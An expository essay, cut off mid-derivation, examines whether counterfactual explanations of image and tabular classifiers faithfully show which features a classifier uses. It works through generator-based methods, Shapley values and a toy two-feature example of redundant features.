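# Faithfulness of counterfactual explanations when the classifier is imperfect and uses redundant features

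## What a counterfactual explanation claims about a classifier

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into accepted and refused, or brain scans into healthy and diseased. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions, with European data protection law in mind. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. A refused applicant can use this explanation to contest the decision or plan a better application without knowing the model's internals.

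When the inputs are images, the explanation is a second image. A doctor might compare a scan that the classifier labels as diseased with an altered copy that it labels as healthy. If the copy lacks a bright patch, the doctor concludes that the classifier relied on the patch. However, the two images show only that the classifier labels them differently. Whether the doctor's inference is sound depends on how the altered copy was made.

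### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues keep the trained classifier, f, fixed and search over inputs. With x for the original, x′ for a candidate and y′ for the output they want, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is a classification loss, the squared difference between f's output on the candidate x′ and the target. The second term, the distance d, penalizes candidates far from x, which keeps the search from returning an arbitrary member of the other class. The number λ sets the weight of missing the target relative to moving away from x. In practice, one raises λ step by step and solves for x′ again each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

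For the distance they suggest, as a first choice,

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the dataset. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies widely anyway. Summing absolute differences tends to leave most features exactly where they were, which makes for short explanations.

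The choice of distance can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One Black student had a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With plain squared differences as the distance, the search raised the grade-point average to an absurd 5.3 and barely changed the exam score. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search raised the grade-point average only to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

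If x′ is an exact solution, f uses every feature that differs between x and x′, meaning that changing the feature while holding the others fixed alters f's output for at least some inputs. If f ignored one of those features, restoring its original value would shorten the distance without affecting f's output, so x′ would not be the closest solution. However, f may also use features that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race. If the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, that is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies behind a decision.

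### Valid, close, plausible and faithful

A counterfactual is *valid* if f assigns it to the target class, and *close* if it is a small distance from the original. The objective includes only these two properties. Later work on images usually adds that a counterfactual should be *plausible*, meaning that it looks like it could have come from the data distribution, which is whatever process produces real scans or real applications. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, treat these three as the defining properties. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, put thresholds on them: the distance must be at most δ, f must rate the target class as the most probable one, and the density of the real data at x′ must be at least ε.

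A counterfactual is *faithful* if the changes it highlights are the ones f's output depends on. None of the properties listed above covers this.

Papers define fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness differently. Vaeth and colleagues use "fidelity" for what most others call plausibility. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues use it for agreement with the model's prediction, which every valid counterfactual has by construction. They define faithfulness as consistency with what the model has learned about the data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) likewise contrasts this with plausibility, meaning consistency with the data itself. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), "plausibility" means how convincing an explanation is to people. That paper warns that if a judge relies on an explanation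 of a reoffending prediction, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case, and the warning applies to counterfactuals too.

A variation on the loan example, with invented numbers, shows how the first three properties can hold without the fourth. Suppose the bank's model looks only at income and accepts anyone who earns at least £45,000, while nearly all applicants have savings of about a tenth of their income. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £3,000. A search limited to plausible inputs returns an applicant with an income of £45,000 and savings of £4,500. The model accepts this applicant, no nearer plausible applicant would be accepted, and the bank regularly sees applicants like this. But the extra savings have no effect on the decision, so someone who starts saving because of the explanation has misread the model. The earlier guarantee no longer helps, because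 returning savings to £3,000 would shorten the distance but produce an applicant unlike any in the data, which the plausibility requirement rules out.

### Why image methods use a generator

For a loan model, dropping the plausibility requirement could restore the guarantee. This does not work for images, because an unrestricted search over pixels tends to return an adversarial example, an image that a person cannot tell from the original but that the classifier puts in another class, often with high confidence. Computer scientists had already been making adversarial examples for some years by solving essentially the same optimisation problem, and Wachter and colleagues conceded that such a perturbation is "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) later identified conditions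 under which counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

The search goes wrong more often on images than on tables, and Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points to the size of the input space as the reason. Training images fill a tiny part of that space, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that f puts in another class is therefore unlikely to resemble the training images of that class. It probably lies in a region that training never covered, where f has to extrapolate and often errs. Tables with a few meaningful columns have simpler dependencies, models extrapolate better on them, and changing one or two columns often leaves the relations between columns intact.

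Researchers disagree about what separates an adversarial example from a proper counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues blamed unsuitable distance functions and said that the altered images do not come from a "possible world" because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both accounts because single-pixel attacks are already as sparse as possible, and some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They argue that the difference is whether the altered features mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant but the value of one pixel does not. Freiesleben prefers to distinguish the two by the correct label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly, so a classifier that never erred would have counterfactuals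 but no adversarial examples.

Browne and Swift's diagnosis seems the most useful for the question of faithfulness. The closest adversarial image passes the test set out above, since f does respond to the pixels that changed. It is an accurate account of f, but people can't interpret it.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared three counterfactual methods on handwritten digits. They trained a simple network to over 90% test accuracy, took an image of a nine that it classified correctly, and used each method to generate a counterfactual that the network would classify as a seven. The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven. The search method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A second method, which relies on the network's own confidence estimates, produced an image that looked like an adversarial example. The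 third, REVISE, produced a much more believable seven.

What REVISE adds is a generator, a model trained on example images whose outputs resemble them. Vaeth and colleagues give the reasoning in general form. Nobody can compute the true density of real images, so a learned approximation stands in for it, and the search considers only what the generator can produce:

$$\arg\max_{x'\sim p_g}\;\; \lambda\,p_f(y'\mid x') - d(x',x)$$

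Here $p_g$ is the generator's distribution over images and $p_f(y'\mid x')$ is the probability that f gives to the target class. Early methods of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders. According to Oueslati and colleagues, GANs are often unstable to train and variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, which helped diffusion models become the standard. Diffusion models build an image by removing noise step by step, and *FiRe* (2026) attributes their rise to their strong prior over images.

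A drawback of using a generator is that the final image depends on two models. The classifier determines whether the class has changed, and the generator determines which images are possible. If bright patches and swelling always occur together in the training scans, a generator will tend to remove both, even if the classifier responds to only one. Altmeyer and colleagues say that REVISE's explanations no longer depend exclusively on the model they explain, and that it is "much less clear" whether its better-looking image of a seven is also the more faithful one.

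Using a generator does not entirely rule out adversarial examples. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that f can also have spurious local bumps among realistic images, and that a minimal change may exploit one of them. Bender and colleagues also stress the difference between explaining a classifier and editing an image. If a classifier relies on the background of a photograph, they prefer an ugly counterfactual that exposes this to a beautiful one that does not.

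### True to the model or true to the data

The two sources correspond to a distinction that *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws for another kind of explanation, Shapley values, which divide the credit for a single prediction among the features. The calculation reveals the features one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each one shifts the model's expected output. The result depends on how one fills in the hidden features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the revealed ones, which breaks the correlations in the data. The observational version uses values that usually accompany the revealed ones, which keeps the correlations.

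For a linear model, the interventional credit of feature i is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so a feature that the model does not use gets no credit. Observational Shapley values can credit an unused feature because it correlates with features that the model does use. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Observational Shapley values still gave body mass index a share of the credit. The interventional version avoids this, but it requires querying the model on combinations of values that may never occur.

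Other researchers had argued that one version or the other is correct in general. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give a case for each.

The first example is credit risk, where an applicant who has been refused wants to know what this bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This illustrates the benefit of being "true to the model", but it is a weak test because the result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley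 value.

In the second case, the model is only a means to an end. A biologist who wants to know which genes govern the response to a cancer drug isn't interested in one particular regression, since many others might fit equally well. Chen and colleagues took gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick only a few from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. Interventional values also recovered more of the 40 when the Lasso was replaced with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. The Elastic Net took seconds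 to fit, while the observational calculation had taken six hours.

Chen and colleagues add that being true to the model is the better choice for most explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make the same distinction between ground truth in the data-generating process and ground truth in the model's behaviour. They also choose the model's behaviour, even when the model relies on spurious correlations.

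The distinction applies fairly directly to counterfactuals. An auditor who suspects that a scan classifier responds to a hospital's label in the corner needs an image that is true to the model. A researcher studying how a disease looks may prefer one that shows every visible difference, including those f ignores. A generator is biased towards the second kind of image because it tends to change features together when they are correlated in the data.

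### Two features, four classifiers

The two versions of the Shapley value agree when the features are independent. A small artificial example is enough to study the opposite extreme, where one feature completely determines the other. The images in this example show a single object with two features, shape and brightness. Each feature is either plus or minus, and in every image that occurs, both match the class. The features are redundant because they carry the same information about the class.

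The first of four example classifiers uses only the shape, and the second uses only the brightness. The third outputs plus only if both features are plus, and the fourth outputs plus if either feature is plus.

| Shape | Brightness | Occurs in the data | Shape only | Brightness only | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | yes, class plus | + | + | + | + |
| − | − | yes, class minus | − | − | − | − |
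| + | − | no | + | − | − | + |
| − | + | no | − | + | − | + |

All four classifiers are 100% accurate and give the same answers on any test set drawn from these data. They differ only on the two mixed combinations, which never occur. The first classifier uses only shape, and the second uses only brightness. The other two use both features, since changing either one can change the answer when the other is held at a suitable value.

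Training is biased towards some of these solutions. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a similar set-up, built from synthetic shapes and photographs of faces, in which several cues predict the label equally well. The trained networks still tended to rely on simple cues such as colour. A network trained on the two-feature images might well rely on brightness, but its accuracy would not reveal this.

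## The assumption that the classifier is perfect

The doctor who sees a bright patch vanish from the altered scan, and concludes that f uses the patch, relies on three premises:

1. The counterfactual changes features that separate the classes in the data.
2. f labels the data correctly.
3. No other features separate the classes.

Therefore, f uses the changed features.

Here, features separate the classes if they alone determine the class of every input that the data distribution can produce.

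The conclusion follows if all three premises hold. Suppose the counterfactual changes only the patch. By premise 3, the rest of the scan does not determine the class, so the data distribution can produce a healthy scan and a diseased scan that match in everything except the patch. By premise 2, f labels both correctly and therefore differently. The scans differ only in the patch, so f uses it. If the counterfactual changes several features and some can substitute for others, the argument shows only that f uses at least one of the changed features, a problem discussed in the next section.

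Without premise 2, the argument fails at the pair of matching scans, because f may give both scans the same label and be wrong about one. High test accuracy does not rule this out, because such pairs may be rare and a classifier that is right 99% of the time could make all its errors on them.

The argument would also work with a weaker assumption than perfect accuracy. Let b be the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach without the changed features. If f's accuracy is higher than b, f must use at least one of them. Otherwise, its accuracy is no evidence that it uses any of them. For images, b is hard to find. One could cover the patch in every scan and train a new network on the covered scans, but that network's accuracy is only a lower bound on b, since a better network might extract more information from the rest of the scan.

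Premise 2 is easy to overlook because "diseased" names both the patient's condition and f's output. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) separates the two. A prediction is always an effect of the input, whereas the true label may be a cause of the input, as when a disease produces the patch. The rule that generates the true label therefore generally differs from the rule f learned. Whether a counterfactual method confuses them depends largely on what its generator learned from.

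### Generators that learn from true labels

Some generators never use f. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) proposes a method whose only input is two sets of images sorted by their true class, such as brain scans with and without a tumour. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a second network splits the code into a common part and a class-specific part. During training, a discriminator is trained to predict from the common part which set the image came from, and the splitting network is trained to make this impossible. Further networks check that the class-specific part can't be predicted from the common part. To make a counterfactual, the method combines the common part of one scan with the class-specific part of a scan from the other set.

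The swaps mostly have the intended effect. A classifier that He and Gori trained on real images gave the intended label to 91% of the altered brain scans, and to 98% of the images in a comparison of two types of blood cell. They present it as an advantage that the swaps don't depend on the classifier being explained, because using a classifier to guide the changes can bring its biases, such as a sensitivity to shortcut features, into the image.

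That independence suits research on tumours, but an auditor wants to find those biases. The method would produce the same image for every classifier trained on these scans, including one that responds only to a hospital's label in the corner. Only premises 2 and 3 therefore link the image to any particular f. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, already describes such a method, which is based on a variational autoencoder and uses the training data directly instead of the trained model.

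In a variant of the two-feature example, the two classes are equally common, and shape always matches the class, while brightness matches it in only 90% of images. The classifier f uses only brightness, so it is 90% accurate. This is the best accuracy possible without shape, so by the test above, f's accuracy is not evidence that it uses shape.

Suppose an image has minus shape and minus brightness, and f correctly labels it minus. A generator that redraws both features from the true plus class changes shape to plus in every counterfactual and brightness to plus in 90% of them, and f's output flips in 90%. Ranking features by how often they change therefore puts shape first, although f does not use it.

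This is harder to notice because researchers often discard counterfactuals as invalid when they do not flip f's prediction. In this example, every remaining image has changed in both shape and brightness, so the two features look equally important. The discarded images were the informative ones, because their shape changed but their brightness and f's prediction did not.

### Generators that learn from predictions

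An obvious remedy is to sort the generator's training images by f's predictions instead of their true labels. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) does this with a method called TIME, which needs only f's outputs and so also works on black-box classifiers.

TIME builds on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. It first uses all the training images, without labels, to learn a new "word" for the general look of the dataset, such as centred faces. It then learns another word for each class, using only the images that f assigns to that class. To explain a prediction, TIME runs the diffusion process backwards from the original image to a noisy version, with the word for the predicted class in the prompt. It then removes the noise with the word for the target class, while pushing the image away from the predicted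 class. If f's prediction does not change, TIME repeats the process with more noise or a stronger push.

On face photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset, TIME flipped a smile classifier's prediction in 97.1% of cases and an age classifier's in 89.9%. Stronger settings flipped more predictions but also changed the faces more. In a test on 1,000 faces, the mildest settings flipped 30% of predictions with a face similarity score of 0.90, while the strongest flipped 95% with a score of 0.63.

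TIME did worse on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes in which a classifier decides whether a car should stop or move forward. It flipped 81.8% of predictions but, as Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge, changed the entire scene. They still found the images useful for debugging. In one, red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared when the prediction changed from stop to move. Such an image gives the debugger two possible causes but does not show which one changed f's prediction.

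The two-feature example shows more clearly what sorting by predictions achieves. Every image that f labels plus has plus brightness, and 90% have a plus shape. If a generator starts from the same minus image and redraws both features from this group, it changes brightness in 100% of cases and shape in 90%.

| Source of the new features | Shape changes | Brightness changes | f flips |
|---|---|---|---|
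| True plus class | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| True plus class, valid results only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images that f labels plus | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The ranking is now right, but the unused feature, shape, still changes nine times out of ten, so a user who sees a single counterfactual will most likely see both features change. Ten counterfactuals will all show both changes about 35% of the time, and a user needs 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in which shape stayed the same.

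A more accurate classifier makes this worse. If brightness matched the class in 99% of images, f would be 99% accurate, shape would change in 99% of counterfactuals, and the user would need 299 of them for the same chance. Sorting images by prediction differs from sorting them by true label only where f makes mistakes, so the method's information about f comes from exactly those images on which premise 2 fails.

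Some methods use more information from f than its labels. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow model to move an image gradually from one class to another. The method groups the training images by f's predictions and pairs each source image with a similar one from the target class. The model then learns the direction from the source image to the target image. An additional loss penalizes the model if f does not assign the moved image to the target class, and the weight of this loss grows towards the end of the path. However, the model still learns from all the differences between the paired images, including those that f ignores.

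### Generators that follow the classifier's gradients

Another family of methods uses f while making each image. The gradient of f measures how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and these methods use it to steer a diffusion model. According to Sevellec and colleagues, DiME adds noise to the original image, removes it, computes f's gradient on the result and uses that gradient to correct the noisy image. It repeats these steps until f's prediction changes. ACE first constructs an adversarial attack on f, then uses a diffusion model's denoising process to turn the attack into a visible change.

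The steering itself does not rely on the assumption that f is right. If f uses only brightness, its gradient changes brightness and leaves shape alone. The diffusion model can reintroduce the assumption, because it has learned from real images that bright objects usually have a plus shape and may add one while removing the noise. How often this happens depends on the amount of noise and the strength of the steering, so there is no fixed percentage to compare with the table.

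A helper model can also reintroduce the assumption. Gradients of ordinary classifiers often point towards adversarial noise, so DVCE, another method in this family, adds a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Where the two gradients disagree, DVCE projects the second classifier's gradient onto a cone around f's gradient. This limits how far the helper can pull the image away from what f responds to, but the helper can still influence the edit within the cone. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the helper. It prunes f's adversarial gradient and restricts the edit to regions that other explanation methods mark as important.

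### Choosing the edits first and asking the classifier afterwards

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite order, first choosing edits that make sense to people and then checking whether f responds. They object that methods like TIME leave too much to the diffusion model. If it adds a blob that looks like a bus, a viewer may conclude that buses matter to f, when f may only have reacted to a shift in pixel values.

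The method describes each image as a list of objects, such as a car, a pole and a person. It finds the most similar image that f places in the target class and computes the lowest-weight set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The weight of each edit comes from distances between words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. An image editor not trained on the dataset makes the edits one at a time, repainting only the area around the object. The method runs f after each edit and stops when the prediction changes.

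Spanos and colleagues measured how well the classifier f agrees with human judgement by comparing the number of edits needed to change f's label with the number after which volunteers thought the label should change. On the driving scenes, DenseNet, a convolutional network, changed its label after 5.2 edits on average, while the volunteers would have changed theirs after 2.2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large vision-language model used as a classifier, the figures were 2.2 and 1.3. In one scene, removing the car that blocked the road was enough to change the label for both the volunteers and Claude. DenseNet changed its label only after six edits, which also removed the pavement and a building.

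Spanos and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that DenseNet does not share human semantics. If f keeps its answer after the car disappears, removing the car was not sufficient to change the answer in that scene, but f may still use the car and have become less confident. The eventual flip is also hard to interpret. Volunteers judged only about 60% of DenseNet's counterfactuals to be visually correct, so DenseNet may have responded to accumulated damage to the image rather than to the last edit.

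The contrast between types of model also disappears on another dataset, Visual Genome, which shows everyday scenes. The convolutional network ResNet18 needed about 2.5 edits there, roughly as many as the two Claude models. Spanos and colleagues describe their group of volunteers as modest in size and the results as early insights.

A more telling result is that V-CECE failed to change DenseNet's label for between 11% and 15% of the driving scenes. In theory, applying the full set of edits guarantees a new label, because the edited image then contains the same objects as one that f already places in the target class. So either the editor did not carry out the edits properly, or DenseNet uses something that a list of objects leaves out.

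### Moving past the learned boundary

The methods so far try to find out what makes f switch class. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims for images that also belong to the target class in reality. It starts from the gap between the learned boundary, where f switches class, and the true boundary, where the correct label switches. A search that stops as soon as f's output changes may return an image in this gap, such as a handwritten digit that f labels as a six but that lacks the features of a real six. Cao and colleagues call such counterfactuals uninformative and potentially misleading, and call those that cross the true boundary "reliable".

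LeapFactual first compresses the image into a code z. A flow model, which Cao and colleagues train on such codes and f's predictions for them, then moves the code in two stages:

$$z_{\text{lift}} = z + \int_1^0 \gamma_{\text{lift}}\, v(t, z_t, y)\,dt, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{lift}} + \int_0^1 \gamma_{\text{land}}\, v(t, z_t, y')\,dt$$

Here v is the direction of movement that the flow model has learned, y is f's current label, y′ is the target, and $z_t$ is the code's position at time t. The lift removes information about the current class, ideally leaving only what varies within a class, such as handwriting style. The landing then adds information about the target class. Together they make one "leap", and the two γ values set the step sizes.

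If the lift and the landing both had a step size of 1, a single leap would replace all the class information. LeapFactual instead blends the classes by taking many leaps with a smaller step size, equal for both. It queries f after each leap. Once f gives the target label, further blending has no effect, because the lift removes exactly what the landing adds. To go further, LeapFactual uses injection, in which the lift has a smaller step size than the landing. Each leap then adds more information about the target class than it removes, even though f already gives the target label.

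In the injection stage, the flow model uses only the labels that f assigns to images, not the true labels, so injection moves the code towards a more typical image among those that f assigns to the same class. This can bring the code across the true boundary if most images that f classifies as sixes really are sixes. LeapFactual therefore needs a weaker version of premise 2, that f classifies typical images correctly. If most of the images that f assigns to a class don't belong to it, injection could push the code in the wrong direction.

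Cao and colleagues first tested LeapFactual on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with tools for measuring properties such as stroke thickness. The classifier was a small network with 96.58% test accuracy. They compared LeapFactual with a gradient search through a generator and with a generator conditioned on the class. They describe such class-conditioned generators as conditioned on the classifier's output, but the one in this test used the dataset's labels. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that received the target label and the average relative change in two of the six properties they measured.

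| Method | Target label reached | Change in area | Change in stroke thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 82.8% | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Conditional generator | 94.2% | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| LeapFactual, blending only | 98.7% | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 0.230 | 0.090 |

Blending did best on similarity. Injection changed all six properties more, according to Cao and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it improves correctness "without compromising similarity". The change in area rose by more than a third, while the share of counterfactuals with the target label rose by 0.4 percentage points. Their simplified model of the code may explain the larger changes, because in that model injection strengthens the class information and shrinks the part specific to the original.

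The second test used Galaxy10, a set of about 18,000 galaxy images in ten classes. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on 20% of the training data and a strong one on all of it. For every image in that 20%, they generated counterfactuals of the weak classifier for each of the other nine classes. They then labeled these counterfactuals with their target classes, added them to the weak classifier's training data, and trained it again.

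The weak classifier's accuracy was initially 81.07%. It fell to 79.67% with the full set of standard counterfactuals, which come from blending alone, but rose from the initial level to 82.37% with the full set of reliable ones, about a third of the way to the strong classifier's 85.30%. These figures are averages over five runs with uncertainties of at most 0.4 points, so both changes are probably real.

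Cao and colleagues also used the strong classifier as an oracle classifier to check where the images lay. It agreed with the target label for only 47% of the standard counterfactuals, but for 82% after 25 injection leaps. Over the same leaps, structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and another measure of visual difference doubled. The 82% is somewhat inflated, because they had used the strong classifier's scores to choose the injection settings.

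### Does the extra push explain the classifier or correct it?

The Galaxy10 results show that reliable counterfactuals are better training data, but not that they explain the weak classifier better. If a classifier is often wrong near its boundary, images that show that boundary accurately will often have the wrong label, and training on them should hurt performance. The drop to 79.67% is therefore to be expected if the standard counterfactuals showed the weak classifier's boundary accurately. But unrealistic images could do similar damage, so the drop doesn't prove that the standard counterfactuals were faithful.

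In the 90% example, starting from minus shape and minus brightness, the smallest change that flips f is to brightness alone. The resulting counterfactual has minus shape and plus brightness, a combination that makes up 5% of the data. It is valid, close and reasonably plausible, and it highlights the only feature that f uses. Its true class is still minus, so Cao and colleagues would count it as misleading. Making it reliable would require changing the shape too, which f ignores. That extra change corrects for f's error but makes the explanation less faithful.

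Injection may instead strengthen features that f does use, making a subtle change easier to see. Cao and colleagues show this with photographs of faces, where injection made the change in expression more obvious. But f already gives the target label when injection begins, so none of the changes injection makes are necessary for the switch in label. Showing the images from before and after injection separately would let a viewer tell the two stages apart.

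A plausibility requirement alone can introduce the same correction. Sevellec and colleagues require a counterfactual to have at least a certain density among inputs of the target class. If the true labels define that class, the image with minus shape and plus brightness has zero density and is excluded. If f's predictions define the class, as in the sets they use to train their model, the same image makes up 10% of the class and can pass. Using the true labels therefore excludes every counterfactual that f misclassifies, and these are the most direct evidence of which features f uses.

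### Counterfactuals that connect to correctly labelled data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) made an earlier proposal that ties counterfactuals to the data in a different way. They worry about pockets, small regions where f predicts a class although no training example of that class lies there. A pocket may result from overfitting or from f extrapolating to where it had no data. They write that a physician would find an explanation unconnected to any existing medical case "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous".

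They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a training example of the target class that f labels correctly, and f's prediction stays the same along the whole path. Since nobody can check every point on a path, they accept a chain of sampled points, each within a small distance of the next.

To estimate how common the problem is, they measured the distance from each test example to the nearest training example that f correctly placed in the other class. They sampled points within that distance of the test example and looked for groups that f also placed in the other class but that had no chain connecting them to a correctly classified training example. They ran this on four small tabular datasets, mostly with random forests. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the test examples had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure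 was for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

Existing search methods did not reliably avoid the pockets. For test examples with many unjustified counterfactuals nearby, between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals that three methods returned were justified. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) adds a proximity test. It compares the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly labelled example of its class with that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour. A counterfactual can pass this test and still be unjustified, since a pocket may lie close to real data.

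Laugel and colleagues require less than Cao and colleagues do. In the 90% example, the image with minus shape and plus brightness is justified because gradually changing its shape to plus produces an image that f correctly labels plus, and f's output stays the same throughout since f doesn't use shape. A justified counterfactual can therefore have the wrong label and still show faithfully what f uses. A classifier can also be inaccurate even when all its counterfactuals are justified. Laugel and colleagues note that a logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, yet a logistic regression can be wrong very often. Adversarial examples also seem to be justified, according to their early experiments.

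Even this milder requirement hides some facts about f. A pocket is a real part of f's behaviour, and any input that falls into it will get the pocket's prediction. An auditor looking for faults in a lending model would want to know about a pocket in which it approves loans for no good reason. Laugel and colleagues concede this conflict in their conclusion, arguing that no satisfactory method yet produces explanations faithful to both the classifier and the ground truth.

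As with the two versions of the Shapley value, the better aim depends on the purpose. If someone contests a refused loan, an explanation that corrects the bank's model without saying so would hide the grounds for the complaint. An astronomer who wants to know what distinguishes round galaxies from cigar-shaped ones has no interest in a weak classifier's mistakes and is better off with the reliable image. The correction matters even more for a patient who asks what would have to change, because a counterfactual that stops at the learned boundary may show a scan that f classifies as healthy but a doctor would still call diseased.

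## How redundant features hide what the classifier uses

Even if f never makes a mistake, a counterfactual can change features that f ignores. Inferring that f uses the changed features also requires that no other features separate the classes, but in real data several often do. For example, diseased tissue may be both bright and swollen, and people with high incomes usually have savings too.

### Redundancy in the data and in the model

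Two features are *redundant in the data* if they carry the same information about the class, as shape and brightness do in the two-feature example. Someone who knows one learns nothing more about the class from the other.

For a given input, two features are *redundant in the model* if changing either one alone leaves f's output unchanged but changing both alters it. Either feature is then enough for f to produce that output.

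Features can be redundant in the data without being redundant in the model, and vice versa. The shape-only classifier comes from data with two redundant features, yet changing the shape alone always flips its output. Now suppose a bank's model accepts anyone who earns at least £45,000 or has at least £100,000 in savings. If income and savings are unrelated among its applicants, neither feature can stand in for the other in the data. But an applicant with £60,000 in income and £150,000 in savings could lose either one and still get the loan, so the two features are redundant in the model for this applicant. They are not redundant for an applicant with the same income and no savings.

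Suppose a counterfactual changes both features of a plus image from the two-feature example to minus. If it is valid, f uses at least one of the two features. But it is valid for all four example classifiers (shape only, brightness only, both needed, either enough), so its validity is no evidence about which of the four f is.

### Changing one feature at a time

Editing the features separately does distinguish the four classifiers. The table shows whether f's output flips.

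| Starting image | Feature changed | Shape only | Brightness only | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | Shape | flips | same | flips | same |
| Plus | Brightness | same | flips | flips | same |
| Plus | Both | flips | flips | flips | flips |
| Minus | Shape | flips | same | same | flips |
| Minus | Brightness | same | flips | same | flips |
| Minus | Both | flips | flips | flips | flips |

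Starting from a plus image, the two single edits produce a different pattern for each classifier. The patterns also differ when starting from a minus image, but the last two classifiers swap theirs. If a classifier requires both features for a plus, removing either one changes its answer to minus, but both must be added to change a minus to a plus. If either feature is enough for a plus, both must be removed to change the answer to minus, but adding either one changes a minus to a plus.

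Editing either feature alone in the plus image doesn't change the either-enough classifier's output, but editing both does, which shows that the classifier uses at least one of them. Similarly, if an auditor deletes the hospital's label from diseased scans and f still outputs "diseased", the auditor can't conclude that f ignores the label, because f may treat either the label or the disease itself as enough. Adding the label to healthy scans would show whether it does.

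Scores that measure the effect of removing a feature have the same weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, point out that removing a feature may change the output only a little if f combines it with the others by "or", but a lot if f combines them by "and". They also found that gradients can be tiny for important features. When they scaled the pixels of an image up from black, the output of an object recognition network levelled off, for most images at about a fifth of full intensity. Beyond that point, small changes barely affect the output, even changes to the features that produced the decision.

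Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up f's gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The credits of all features then sum to the total change in f's output. This solves only part of the problem here. Let s and b stand for shape and brightness, with 0 for minus and 1 for plus, and extend the classifiers smoothly to values in between, as sb for "both needed" and s + b − sb for "either enough". Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the credit for shape is

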